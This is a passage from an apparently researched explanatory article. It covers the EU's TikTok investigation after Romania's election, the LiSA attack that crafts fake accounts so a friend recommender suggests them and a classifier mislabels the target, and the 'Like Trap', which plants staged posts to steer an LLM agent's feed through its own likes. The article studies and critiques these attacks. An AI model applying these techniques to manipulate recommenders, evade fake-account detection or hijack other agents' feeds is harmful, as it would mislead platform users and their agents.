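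All 1,000 agents also run on the same language model. If it overreacts to rude comments, every agent will too, and adding more agents won't correct the error. Zhang, Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may bias the simulation.

TrendSim also differs from the Romanian case because every simulated user can open the trending topic from a central page, so the attack changes the discussion around the topic but not whether the platform shows it to them. Its attackers try to upset people or spread rumours, whereas the Romanian commenters praised a candidate. TrendSim therefore provides no direct evidence on whether friendly comments would lead somebody to follow a politician, let alone vote for him.

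### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services such as TikTok that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including actual or foreseeable harm to elections and public debate. They must examine how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, and whether deliberate manipulation of the service, including fake or automated use, makes the risks worse. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

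The Act doesn't require TikTok to stop every covert campaign. A platform could comply even though one campaign got through, provided it had anticipated coordinated commenting and taken sensible precautions. It could also be in breach if it never considered the danger, even if no campaign had any effect. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed won Georgescu votes, so a fine wouldn't mean that it had.

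These rules are hard to apply to coordinated volunteers. The Act gives fake and automated use as examples of manipulation, so other kinds could also count. But a real supporter who posts a campaign's video because someone on Telegram asked her to is also taking part in politics, and a platform that suppressed all such activity would silence much ordinary campaigning. Hidden payments and fake accounts are easier to condemn, and TikTok's own rules forbid paid political content and networks that mislead its users or systems.

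The Commission opened its case over the Romanian election on 17 December 2024. According to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*, the Commission is examining how TikTok handled the risks of artificial amplification, coordinated manipulation and automated accounts. It is also reviewing TikTok's political advertising policies and whether TikTok's precautions adequately considered Romania's language and regional circumstances. The evidence includes the declassified notes and TikTok's risk assessments from 2023 and 2024.

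Romania could have involved the Commission earlier. Member states may ask for a meeting with the large platforms before an election, as Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland did in 2024. Romania asked only on 26 November, two days after the first round (Lefterescu, 2026, *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE*). Such meetings are voluntary, and one in October might not have uncovered the campaign, but it would have given officials and TikTok a chance to settle how to label candidates' videos.

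According to the Commission, TikTok has since introduced measures to better detect and label political accounts. But in the five weeks before Romania repeated the election in May 2025, the monitoring group Democracy Reporting International still found 323 suspect accounts impersonating candidates or parties (*323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*).

In January 2026, the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting facts and data, and one of them replied that Europe needed rapid responses instead of findings after the event. On 8 October, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the investigation was still under way and now drew on evidence from later European elections. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 6 November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of breaking the Act with feeds that draw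 people into ever more videos about sadness or body image. TikTok rejects the accusation, which did not concern the Romanian election.

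## LiSA: using a link recommender to mislead an account classifier

Zhang and colleagues published the LiSA attack in February 2025 and tested it in a laboratory on stored copies of five networks. They ran the recommender themselves, so they could check every suggestion it made, which outsiders can't do on TikTok.

LiSA attacks both a link recommender and a node classifier. The attacker creates a small group of fake nodes with no links to the real network and designs them so that the recommender suggests them to a chosen target. If the target links to them, the classifier tends to mislabel the target because it uses a node's neighbours to classify it. In the experiments, a fixed rule determined which suggestions the target accepted, and no people took part.

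### Who makes the link

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds a fake node and links it to the target himself. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) tested an attack limited to one fake node and one link per target. It made a common type of classifier misclassify 99.90% of targets in a network built from Reddit data.

Newer work still assumes that the attacker can link a fake node to its victim. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) always connects the two. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), Lan and Yuan give each fake node a "mandatory" link to the target. Their motivating example is an attacker who creates new accounts and connects them to existing users, but the nodes in all four of their test networks are academic papers.

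*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of attack, which misleads a link predictor by adding and removing links in the existing graph. To do this on a social network, an attacker would have to take over people's accounts or get into the platform's database.

LiSA's attacker can do neither. He can create accounts, fill in their profiles and make them friends with one another, but a link to the target forms only if the recommender suggests it and the target accepts.

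### How an isolated group gets recommended

A recommender that relies on shared friends would never suggest these fake accounts, because they share no friends with real users. LiSA instead attacks two recommenders introduced in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016).

The simpler one, the graph auto-encoder or GAE, works in two steps. An encoder, which is a graph neural network, turns the features of a node and its neighbours into an embedding. A decoder then compares two embeddings by taking their dot product, as in the image-based recommender that Liu and Larson attacked:

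probability of a link = σ(z₁ · z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two embeddings, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The variational version, VGAE, represents each node with a range of likely embeddings instead of a single one.

Neither version needs a path between the fake node and the target. The encoder can compute the fake node's embedding from that node's features and those of its fake neighbours. If this embedding matches the target's, the recommender suggests the fake node even though it is outside the network.

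### Why the two aims conflict

A fake account must resemble the target for the recommender to suggest it, but it must also differ from the target to make the classifier go wrong. In the first section's example, the target's share of medical posts is 0.9, and its two friends' shares are 0.8 and 0.7. The classifier labels the target a health worker if the average is at least 0.7.

Suppose the recommender also uses the share of each account's posts that are about its city, which is 0.8 for the target. It scores each candidate by multiplying the candidate's numbers by the target's corresponding numbers and adding the results. The classifier uses only the share of posts about medicine.

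| Candidate | Medicine | City | Recommender's score | Average for medicine after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the target | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| Genuine colleague | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Fake that posts only about the city | 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fake that posts about neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The close copy scores highest but does no harm because the average stays above 0.7. The last fake would make the target lose its label, but the recommender would not suggest it. The fake that posts only about the city scores just above the genuine colleague and still lowers the average to 0.6. It succeeds because the two models rely on different information.

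Real classifiers and recommenders overlap much more than these two, so an attacker has less to exploit. The links among the fake accounts help him somewhat, because after two rounds of message passing even a fake account that the target never links to can affect the target's label.

### The two-part loss

LiSA searches for such compromises with a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets better:

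attack loss = L_cls + α × L_link

L_link is low when the recommender gives high scores to links between the target and the fakes. L_cls is low when the classifier, run on the network after the target has accepted the recommender's suggestions, gives the target the label the attacker wants. The attacker picks the label that the classifier ranked second before the attack, presumably because that error is the easiest to cause. The number α sets how much getting the fakes suggested counts compared with getting the target misclassified.

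Suppose each part is the negative logarithm of a probability, a common choice for a loss, and α is 1. With invented probabilities:

| Design of the fakes | Probability of the link | Probability of the wrong label once linked | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copies of the target | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 3.00 = 3.05 |
| Opposites of the target | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.91 + 0.11 = 4.02 |
| A compromise | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87 |

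The logarithm punishes a design severely for failing at either aim, so the search moves towards fakes that do reasonably well at both.

### Taking turns

The attacker can't look inside the platform's models, so he trains two stand-ins, or surrogates: a link recommender with internal settings φ and a node classifier with internal settings θ. The procedure has an inner and an outer loop:

1. He adds a random group of fakes to his copy of the network.
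2. In the inner loop, he trains both surrogates on this combined network, adjusting φ and θ to make each surrogate as accurate as possible.
3. In the outer loop, he leaves the surrogates alone and changes the fakes to lower the attack loss. On odd turns he changes their features, and on even turns the links among them.
4. He returns to the second step and repeats until the fakes stop improving.

The attacker has to keep retraining the surrogate models because every change to the fake accounts changes the network the models learn from. A design that fooled the earlier versions may not fool the new ones.

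Features are numbers, so he can adjust them gradually:

new F = old F − lr × ∇L

F is the table of the fakes' features. The gradient, ∇L, measures how much the attack loss would change if each feature rose slightly, and the learning rate, lr, sets the step size. If raising a feature would increase the loss, the subtraction lowers that feature.

A link either exists or doesn't, so he can't adjust it by a small amount. Instead, he gives every possible link within the group a score:

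link score = ∇L_link + β × ∇L_cls

The first gradient measures how the link would affect the recommender's part of the loss, using the network before the target accepted any suggestions. The second measures the effect on the classifier's part, using the network afterwards, and β sets how much this second part counts. The attacker adds the missing links with the lowest scores, since these should reduce the loss most. He also removes an equal number of existing links with the highest scores, which keeps the number of links in the group constant.

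Alternating between changing links and changing features keeps the search stable. A new link changes how each feature affects the embeddings, so if the attacker altered both at once, each change would be based on calculations that the other had made out of date.

### Results on five networks

Zhang and colleagues picked 1,000 random targets in each network and designed five fake nodes for each. They attacked the targets separately so that one attack couldn't interfere with another. Each target then linked to the three nodes that the recommender scored highest in the network, fake or genuine.

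The link success rate is the share of targets that linked to at least one fake. The attack success rate is the share that the classifier then labelled wrongly. With the GAE recommender and a graph convolutional network (GCN) as the classifier, the results were:

| Network | Nodes | Errors before the attack | Link success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (academic papers) | 2,708 | 18.7% | 52.3% | 48.6% |
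| PubMed (academic papers) | 19,717 | 21.6% | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| Amazon Photo (products) | 7,650 | 7.7% | 31.0% | 30.4% |
| Amazon Computers (products) | 13,752 | 14.7% | 34.0% | 35.5% |
| Facebook pages | 22,470 | 11.7% | 50.4% | 48.0% |

On the Facebook network, 504 of the 1,000 targets linked to a fake, and the classifier's errors rose from 117 to 480. If the other 496 targets kept the usual error rate of 11.7%, they account for about 58 of those errors. The classifier then got about 422 of the 504 linked targets wrong, or 84%, so the attack usually works once a target links to a fake.

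The researchers also tried the VGAE recommender and two other classifiers, SGC and GraphSAGE. SGC is a simplified GCN, while GraphSAGE handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. Across all 30 combinations of network, recommender and classifier, the link success rate ranged from 25.2% to 82.3%.

### The comparison with node injection

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a node injection attack with one fake node per target. They let all the links succeed, then only half of them, then a tenth. On the Facebook network, with the GAE recommender for LiSA, the error rates were:

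| Classifier | No attack | LiSA | Node injection, 100% of links | 50% of links | 10% of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.7% | 48.0% | 71.4% | 43.9% | 17.7% |
| SGC | 26.8% | 61.6% | 74.4% | 46.0% | 28.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 15.1% | 47.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 15.4% |

Node injection damages the GCN much more than LiSA does if every link succeeds, slightly less if half do, and far less if only a tenth do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LiSA may be the better strategy where links are hard to get.

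The decline is mostly arithmetic. If a tenth of the targets have an error rate of 71.4% and the rest stay at 11.7%, the average is 17.7%, the reported figure. The researchers chose the rates of 50% and 10%, so we can't tell from the table how often a recommender would suggest ordinary injected nodes. A separate test on Cora and PubMed suggests it would rarely do so. The embeddings of ordinary injected nodes mostly pointed away from the target's, with a typical similarity of −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those of LiSA's fake nodes were mostly similar to the target's.

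LiSA also had more resources than node injection, with five fake accounts and up to three links, compared with one of each. This may explain the odd results for GraphSAGE, where LiSA caused an error rate of 47.0% although only about half of its targets had linked to a fake account, while node injection caused 17.0% with every link guaranteed. Testing node injection with five fake accounts and three links would show how much of LiSA's success comes from its extra accounts and links and how much from its design.

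### GraphCopy

A simpler way to get recommended, without surrogates or search, is to imitate the target as closely as possible. GraphCopy, which Zhang and colleagues use as a second comparison, duplicates everything within two steps of the target and adds a little random noise to the copies' features.

It does need many fakes, and the number grows roughly with the square of the average number of links per node. On the Facebook network, where pages average about 15 links, it needs about 230 fakes per target, compared with LiSA's five. On the two Amazon networks, attacking a single product requires fakes equal to more than 10% of the network's nodes.

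GraphCopy formed links for more targets than LiSA in 12 of the 30 combinations. On the Facebook network with the VGAE recommender and the GCN classifier, it reached 50.0% of targets and LiSA reached 42.4%. But GraphCopy's links led to a lower error rate, 25.4% against LiSA's 45.0%. LiSA caused more errors in 27 of the 30 combinations. The three exceptions all involve SGC on Amazon data, where the classifier already misclassified 44% to 50% of targets without any attack.

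So LiSA isn't consistently better at getting recommended, even though it trains a surrogate recommender for that purpose. Its main advantages are that it needs very few fakes and that the links it gets are more damaging. One would expect this, because the two aims conflict and GraphCopy pursues only the first.

### Removing parts of the method

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of LiSA one at a time, on Cora and PubMed. When they removed the surrogate classifier, the fake accounts still formed links, but the error rate was only slightly higher than without an attack. The fake accounts formed no links when the surrogate recommender was removed, and the attack had no effect.

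Changing the weights moves the attack between these extremes. On PubMed, giving the recommender's part more weight generally produced more links and fewer errors. But when α was very large, the number of links also fell, because the changes to the features became so large that the search no longer converged.

The fake accounts' features matter more than the links among those accounts. When the researchers adjusted only the links and left the features random, the attack had no effect. Adjusting only the features produced part of the full effect. On a real platform, an attacker's success would therefore depend mainly on what he can write into a profile.

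### Errors that were already there

The attack success rate includes targets that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, so the increase in misclassified targets is more informative. On the Facebook network with the GCN classifier, that share rose from 11.7% to 48.0%, or by 36.3 percentage points. This matters more when the classifier is poor. On Amazon Photo with SGC and the GAE recommender, the attack success rate is 55.5%, but the classifier was already wrong for 50.1% of targets before the attack.

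On Amazon Computers with the same two models, the error rate fell from 44.0% to 43.5%, although 37.7% of the targets had linked to a fake. The drop is five targets in 1,000 and could easily be chance, but the attack clearly added few errors overall. One possible reason is that each target accepted three suggestions, so a target that linked to no fakes gained three genuine neighbours, and one that linked to a single fake gained two. Zhang and colleagues point out elsewhere that genuine neighbours make a target more resistant to the attack, so these links may have corrected some old errors while the fakes caused new ones.

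For the same reason, a fairer baseline than the clean network would be the number of errors after every target accepts three suggestions on a network without fakes. If genuine suggestions tend to improve the labels, LiSA does more damage than the published increase implies. If they tend to make the labels worse, some of the damage comes from the recommender rather than the attacker.

### Nobody could say no

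The rule that the target accepts its top three suggestions leaves out most of what a user does. The link success rate measures exposure because acceptance is fixed at 100%, a higher rate than in any of the Facebook experiments.

Acceptance doesn't make sense for four of the five networks, because a paper or a product can't respond to a suggestion. The Facebook network is closest to the intended setting, but its nodes are pages, which may belong to organisations. A page manager may have different reasons for connecting than a person choosing friends.

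The researchers varied the number of suggestions that a target accepts, using the Amazon Photo dataset. With one accepted link, a single fake caused the most errors, and larger groups caused fewer. With five accepted links, errors peaked at five fakes and then fell slightly, and with ten, they peaked at seven. When there are fewer fakes than links to make, genuine nodes fill the remaining places and partly protect the target. An attacker who doesn't know how many suggestions a target will accept therefore can't choose the best group size.

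### A real friend recommender

LiSA's recommenders rank every node in the network, which would take too much computation on a large platform. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the system that the social network VK uses to recommend friends to 194 million users. The system includes a graph neural network that, like LiSA's recommenders, compares embeddings with a dot product. In a live test, this model increased the number of friends that people added from recommendations by 16%. The result supports the part of LiSA's premise that such models influence whom people befriend.

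But the system differs from LiSA's in three ways that would probably make the attack harder.

VK's model only ranks candidates that an earlier stage has picked. One method used at that stage counts shared friends, giving more weight to those who have few friends themselves. LiSA's fakes would score zero because they share no friends with the target. Another method, retrieval by embedding, uses a learned model and might still pick them. *Robust Training Objectives Improve Embedding-based Retrieval in Industrial Recommendation Systems* (2024) explains that this method can find candidates any number of steps away from the user. Snapchat also retrieves candidates by embedding, but according to *GiGL* (2025), it looks for accounts that resemble the user's friends, not the user. A fake designed to match the target would resemble those friends only as much as the target does.

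VK's model also makes little use of profiles, because Utushkin and colleagues found that profile attributes carry little signal. It uses only gender, age and number of friends, along with numbers that it learns for each user's account ID. The Facebook network in LiSA's tests has 128 features per page, and the attacker sets all of them for his fakes. On VK, he could choose a gender and an age, but he couldn't set the learned numbers through a profile. Setting the fakes' features is the most effective part of LiSA, and on VK there would be few features to set.

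The third difference is that VK's model learns from how people respond to suggestions. It counts a suggestion as a success if it leads to a friendship and as a failure if the user ignores or hides it. If most targets ignored the fakes, the model could learn to rank similar accounts lower. The auto-encoders in LiSA's tests learn only from which links exist, so they would learn nothing from a rejected suggestion.

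The attack might still work on VK, since an attacker would design his fakes for that system and not for GAE. But we can't tell how well it would work from the results on the Facebook network.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs a copy of the whole network, including every node's features, and the correct labels for some nodes. In the tests, 5% of nodes were labelled, or about 1,100 of the Facebook pages. The attacker designed the fakes using the same labelled nodes that were used to train the attacked classifier. This favours the attack, because his surrogates learn from the same examples as the models they imitate. A scammer might guess the labels of public pages by looking at them. Learning which accounts a platform has privately marked as fraudulent would be much harder, and collecting the friend lists of people who hide them would be harder still.

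Computing time is another obstacle, and Zhang and colleagues call it the main limitation of the current version. Designing five fakes took seven seconds on Cora but about 17 minutes on the Facebook network, and the time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Attacking all 1,000 Facebook targets one at a time would take about 12 days on one graphics processor. VK has over 8,600 times as many nodes as the Facebook network, so if the time kept growing at that rate, attacking a single target there would take more than 2,000 years.

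An attacker could instead work on a copy of a small part of the network around the target, such as the staff of one hospital. The fakes might then score well against the candidates in his copy but lose to others he had left out. The researchers plan to try a faster method on larger networks.

The tests also never added all the fakes to the network at once. With five for each of 1,000 targets, the Facebook network would gain 5,000 nodes, an increase of 22%. Fakes designed for one target could then take places in another target's top three. This might weaken the attack by displacing the fakes designed for that target, but it could also help, since links to the other fakes would still be links to the attacker's accounts.

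### Defences left out of the tests

LiSA keeps the features and link counts of its fake nodes close to those of ordinary nodes. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the fakes hard to detect, but they didn't test that claim against any defence.

Some defences rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) argues that injected nodes which break this pattern are easy to detect and remove. LiSA's fakes might do better than ordinary injected nodes, because the recommender has already rated them as similar to the target. But that rating is based on their embeddings, and a defence could compare the profiles themselves. In the hospital example, the fake that posts only about the city passes the recommender's test, but a check on medical posts would find 0 for the fake and 0.9 for the target.

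The group's isolation could also expose it, since the five fakes have links only to one another before any target accepts. The random walks of older Sybil detectors can't reach them, because unlike the Vancouver bots they have no real friends yet. Checking for friends in common, as Irani and colleagues proposed, would also stop the attack before the target sees the fakes.

Sybil detectors could also take account of how easily each user accepts strangers. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) assumes that a platform can find out whether a limited number of users resist requests from fake accounts. It uses this information to identify more genuine users and more of the links that may lead to fakes, and existing Sybil detectors then performed notably better in experiments. LiSA's targets have no resistance.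 A test that gave each target a different chance of refusing would show whether the users who are shown the fakes are also the ones likely to accept them.

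## The Like Trap: steering an AI agent's feed through its own likes

In the LiSA experiments, each target accepted whatever the recommender ranked highest. In the Like Trap, an attack that Xing and colleagues published in September 2026, an LLM agent that runs somebody's social media account chooses which posts to like. The attacker plants a series of posts that closely match the account's profile at first, then match it less and less. When the agent likes an early post, the recommender raises the scores of similar posts, including the next ones in the series.

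Suppose the operator of the fake nurse account wants to reach a real nurse who lets an AI agent run her account. He could start with posts about night shifts, move on to nurses' pay and then to saving on a nurse's salary, and finish with his investment offer. A recommender is unlikely to show the offer to a nurse whose profile never mentions money, but it might do so after her agent has liked several posts about pay and savings.

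### Who lets an agent like posts?

Some people already let software run their accounts. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, can use the internet on its owner's behalf. Xing and colleagues point out that X publishes tools for managing an account through an AI agent, and that third-party software lets agents like posts. Researchers also run accounts this way. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), agents with assigned personas read a platform's feed and decide whether to like each post, follow its author, open the replies or move on. They are instructed to take one of the first three actions at least once every five posts, because an account that only scrolls gives the recommender little to learn from.

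However, X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automated likes, and X tells developers that there are no exceptions. In February, according to PiunikaWeb, X's product lead warned that the company could suspend accounts with no human tapping on the screen. Some agents' owners will ignore these rules or never read them, so the attack could still work on X, but on fewer agents if the company enforces the ban. The rules do allow some automated reposting, so if a recommender learned from reposts as it does from likes, an attacker could try the same trick on an agent that follows the rules.

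### The simulated feed

The tests took place in a simulated social network. In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe software that can simulate a site like X or Reddit with up to a million LLM agents, each with its own profile and a choice of 21 actions. To compare the simulator with reality, they replayed 198 cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users.

Xing and colleagues reduced this network to one agent and a fixed stock of posts. In each round, the software scores every post by the rule from the first section:

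score = similarity to the profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

The recommender keeps the 100 highest-scoring posts as candidates and shows the agent ten of them at random. The agent can like several at once. A liked post leaves the pool for good, but an ignored post can come back in a later round.

The score in the OASIS paper multiplies a post's similarity to the user by the post's recency and by a factor for its author's followers. It has no term for past likes, but Xing and colleagues attribute the like score to OASIS. They say they left out recency and followers to concentrate on similarity.

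### From 0.87 to 0.68

In the paper's example, the best ordinary post has a similarity of 0.9 to the profile, and the post in 100th place has a similarity of 0.8, which is the cut-off for entering the pool. The attacker writes posts in five stages, with similarities of 0.87, 0.8225, 0.775, 0.7275 and 0.68. The first two stages are above the cut-off and can enter the pool on their own, while the other three depend on the agent's likes.

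Suppose the agent's last five likes all went to first-stage posts. An ordinary post at the cut-off also gains from these likes, because it and the liked posts resemble the profile. By the theory's estimate, its similarity to the liked posts is 0.8 × 0.87, or about 0.70, so it scores 0.8 × 1.696 = 1.357. A second-stage post with a similarity of 0.9 to the liked posts scores 0.8225 × 1.9 = 1.563 and ranks above the ordinary post.

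Xing and colleagues turn this comparison into four conditions. Together they guarantee, under the theory's assumptions, that the feed will move along the chain:

1. The first stage must be above the cut-off, so that the agent can see it before it has liked anything.
2. Each stage must be similar enough to the next. If c is the cut-off, s the current stage's similarity to the profile and s′ the next stage's, the similarity between the two stages must be at least c × (1 + c × s) ÷ s′ − 1.
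3. Posts within a stage must be so alike that it hardly matters which of them the agent likes.
4. The last stage must have a similarity to the profile of at least c ÷ (2 − c²), which here is 0.8 ÷ (2 − 0.64) = 0.59. Below that, a post loses to ordinary posts even when the last five likes all went to near-copies of it.

The second condition is the reason for having several stages:

| Step | Similarity to the profile | Similarity needed between the stages | Highest possible |
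|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 to 2 | 0.87 to 0.8225 | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | 0.8225 to 0.775 | 0.71 | 0.997 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 0.775 to 0.7275 | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| Stage 4 to 5 | 0.7275 to 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Straight from 1 to 5 | 0.87 to 0.68 | 0.995 | 0.953 |

The last column follows from geometry. An embedding is like an arrow, and the similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. A post with a similarity of 0.87 to the profile is about 29.5° away from it, and a post at 0.68 is about 47.2° away. The two posts are therefore at least 17.6° apart, so their similarity is at most 0.953. No post can make the direct jump, because that needs a similarity of 0.995.

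One intermediate stage would solve this problem. Going from 0.87 to 0.775 and then to 0.68 requires similarities of 0.75 and 0.91, which are both possible. The paper has two formulas for the minimum number of stages. For these numbers, the formula in the main text gives five and the one in the appendix gives three.

The theory also assumes that ordinary posts lie very close to the profile and are scattered evenly around it, but a similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37°, which isn't very close. It also assumes that the agent sees all 100 candidates and prefers the planted ones. Most importantly, the theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a chain that breaks them may still work.

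### Results for six models

Xing and colleagues took 50 user profiles from OASIS, along with 2,000 ordinary posts from the OASIS data and a collection of tweets about AI. For each profile, a language model wrote 200 posts to plant, 40 per stage. The attacker had to know the profile but not which model the agent ran on. The attacker planted all the posts at the start and changed nothing afterwards. The agent then went through 400 rounds. Xing and colleagues tested six models as the agent.

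The table gives averages per profile. The like rate for planted posts is averaged over five writing styles, each with a small touch meant to appeal to language models, such as a stronger opening or a hint of expertise.

| Model | First round with five last-stage posts in the feed | Planted posts that entered the pool from below the cut-off | Of these, liked | Like rate, planted posts | Like rate, ordinary posts |
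|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 32 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 57 | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 35 | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 | 23.0% | 16.2% |

The attack worked on every model to some degree. Four of the six models liked planted posts clearly more often than ordinary ones, but this preference didn't determine how fast the chain advanced. GPT-5.4-mini liked planted posts at more than twice its rate for ordinary ones, yet the last stage came to fill half its feed later than it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which liked both kinds about equally.

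The order of the models may not be reliable. The paper reports 209 rounds in one place and 185 in another for what appears to be the same GPT-5.4-nano run, a larger difference than the gaps between several of the models.

The result held on four other collections of posts, tested with ten profiles and two of the models. Last-stage posts first filled half the feed after 146 to 262 rounds, and 23% to 46% of the planted posts entered from below the cut-off. The attack also generally worked when the attacker and the recommender used different software to compute embeddings.

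### Half the feed, once

The "half the feed" measure records only the first round in which at least five of the ten posts came from the last stage, so it doesn't show whether the takeover lasted. The feed is a random draw from 100 candidates, so a round can reach five by luck. If 20 of the candidates are last-stage posts, the feed contains two of them on average, and five or more about once in 40 rounds.

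Twenty is realistic, since with GPT-5.4-nano an average of 20 of the 40 last-stage posts entered the pool from below the cut-off at some point. Even if all 40 had been in the pool at once, they would have filled four places in ten on average. The five stages together may well have taken up more of the feed, but the measure counts each stage separately.

Planted posts also had an advantage before the agent had liked anything. In the example, the first two stages contain 80 posts above the cut-off, so they could take up to 80 of the 100 places at the start, depending on how many ordinary posts are well above 0.8. On a platform with only 2,000 other posts, an attacker who knows the profile and writes 80 posts to match it can fill much of the feed without a feedback loop, which matters only for the later stages.

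### What the likes add

Xing and colleagues tested whether the attack needed its intermediate stages by planting only the posts from the last stage. These posts still entered the candidate pool for 40 of the 50 users. When the researchers added the earlier stages, the posts soon reached all 50.

The paper's explanation is that ordinary posts served as the intermediate stages. The planted posts started out as rewritten versions of ordinary posts, so some ordinary posts resemble those in the last stage. When the agent likes these ordinary posts, the last stage's scores rise too.

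A second possible explanation is that liked posts leave the pool, so posts further down the ranking move up. If the like rates in the table are per showing, GPT-5.4-nano liked about 450 of the 4,000 posts it saw. By round 209, about 240 posts would have gone, more than twice the size of the candidate pool. A post that started in 300th place would then be in the top 100 even if likes had no effect on the scores.

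Separating the two effects requires a run in which posts still leave the pool but past likes don't count towards the score. Xing and colleagues included such a run when they varied the like history from zero to 20 posts. With no history, the score is just the similarity to the profile, and a post below the cut-off can enter only when posts above it leave. They report that the later stages arrived sooner with a history of one or five likes than with none. With ten or 20 likes, those stages arrived a little later than with one or five, because old likes for the early stages stayed in the average and favoured more posts of the same kind.

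That is evidence for the loop, and so is a second test, in which giving the like history more weight brought the last three stages into the feed earlier. But the paper shows the run without a history only in a chart, and it discusses how soon the posts arrived, not how many got in. The 48 to 68 posts that entered from below the cut-off are therefore the combined effect of the loop and the emptying pool. Separating the two would require the matching number from the run without a history.

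### Posts that never age

The recency factor that Xing and colleagues removed could have stopped the attack in its tested form. In the OASIS formula, it starts at 1 for a new post and falls to zero after about 172 units of time. It took at least 179 rounds on average for the last stage to fill half a feed. If each round counted as one unit, every planted post would have a score of zero before then, and any fresh ordinary post would rank higher. An attacker could get around this by delaying publication of the later stages, but would then have to guess how far the agent had got.

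The missing follower factor matters too. In OASIS, it is 1 for accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2 for an account with a million. After the agent has liked the first-stage posts, an ordinary post at the cut-off scores 1.357, or about 2.71 if its author has a million followers. A last-stage post from a new account can't score more than 1.36 (0.68 × 2), even if identical to everything the agent has just liked. Simulations can include such details. The one in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), modelled on the Chinese network Weibo, accounts for recency and shows the agents how popular each post is.

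Repetition probably helped the attack as well. GPT-5.4-nano liked 32 (65%) of the 49 planted posts that entered from below the cut-off, but it liked planted posts only 11% of the times they were shown. At that rate, it would have liked about five of the 49 if it had seen each only once, so it must have seen many of them several times. X, by contrast, records which posts it has served to each user, and its feed filters out posts the user has seen.

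A real platform also has far more than 2,000 ordinary posts. With millions, many more would closely match any given profile, and the cut-off would rise. At a cut-off of 0.95, the fourth condition sets the lower bound at 0.95 ÷ (2 − 0.9025) = 0.87. The loop could then bring in posts at most 0.08 below the cut-off, compared with 0.21 in the example. So the attack should be weakest on large platforms and for users with common interests. A user with rare interests would be easier to steer because fewer ordinary posts would closely match her profile.

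Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the OASIS recommender as only roughly similar to those of X and Reddit. For example, it doesn't use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of recommender have different weaknesses.

### How the agent behaved

In each round, the agent's instructions told it to pick a post it wanted to act on. A person scrolling through a feed gets no such instruction and often does nothing. Setup choices like this also affected results in other simulations. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varied how many actions simulated users could take and how strongly the researchers discouraged them from acting too often. As the discouragement grew stronger, the differences between recommenders shrank or disappeared. A larger model was also more active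 than a smaller one in some settings. The like rates in the Like Trap therefore depend partly on how the researchers set up the agent.

In the main tests, the agent also had no memory of what it had liked, so it couldn't notice that its feed was drifting. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), another study based on OASIS, calls the simulator's default agents short-sighted because they reflect little on the past. Xing and colleagues tried giving GPT-5.4-nano a list of its recent likes. The instructions for using the list mattered more than its length. Telling the agent to prefer similar posts made the planted posts take over sooner, while telling it to look for variety delayed them and let far fewer enter from below the cut-off. An owner could give her agent the second instruction without the platform's help.

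For a more realistic test, the researchers replaced the simulated user with OpenClaw, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for all 50 profiles and 400 rounds. They report that planted posts again made up a large part of the feed, but give no figures in the text. The agent was real software, but the feed still came from OASIS. OpenClaw could only like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing, and it had no memory of earlier rounds. It couldn't hide a post, mute an author or ask its owner, as it might on a real platform. The test shows that the attack isn't limited to OASIS's own agents, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to an OpenClaw user on X.

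### No measured harm

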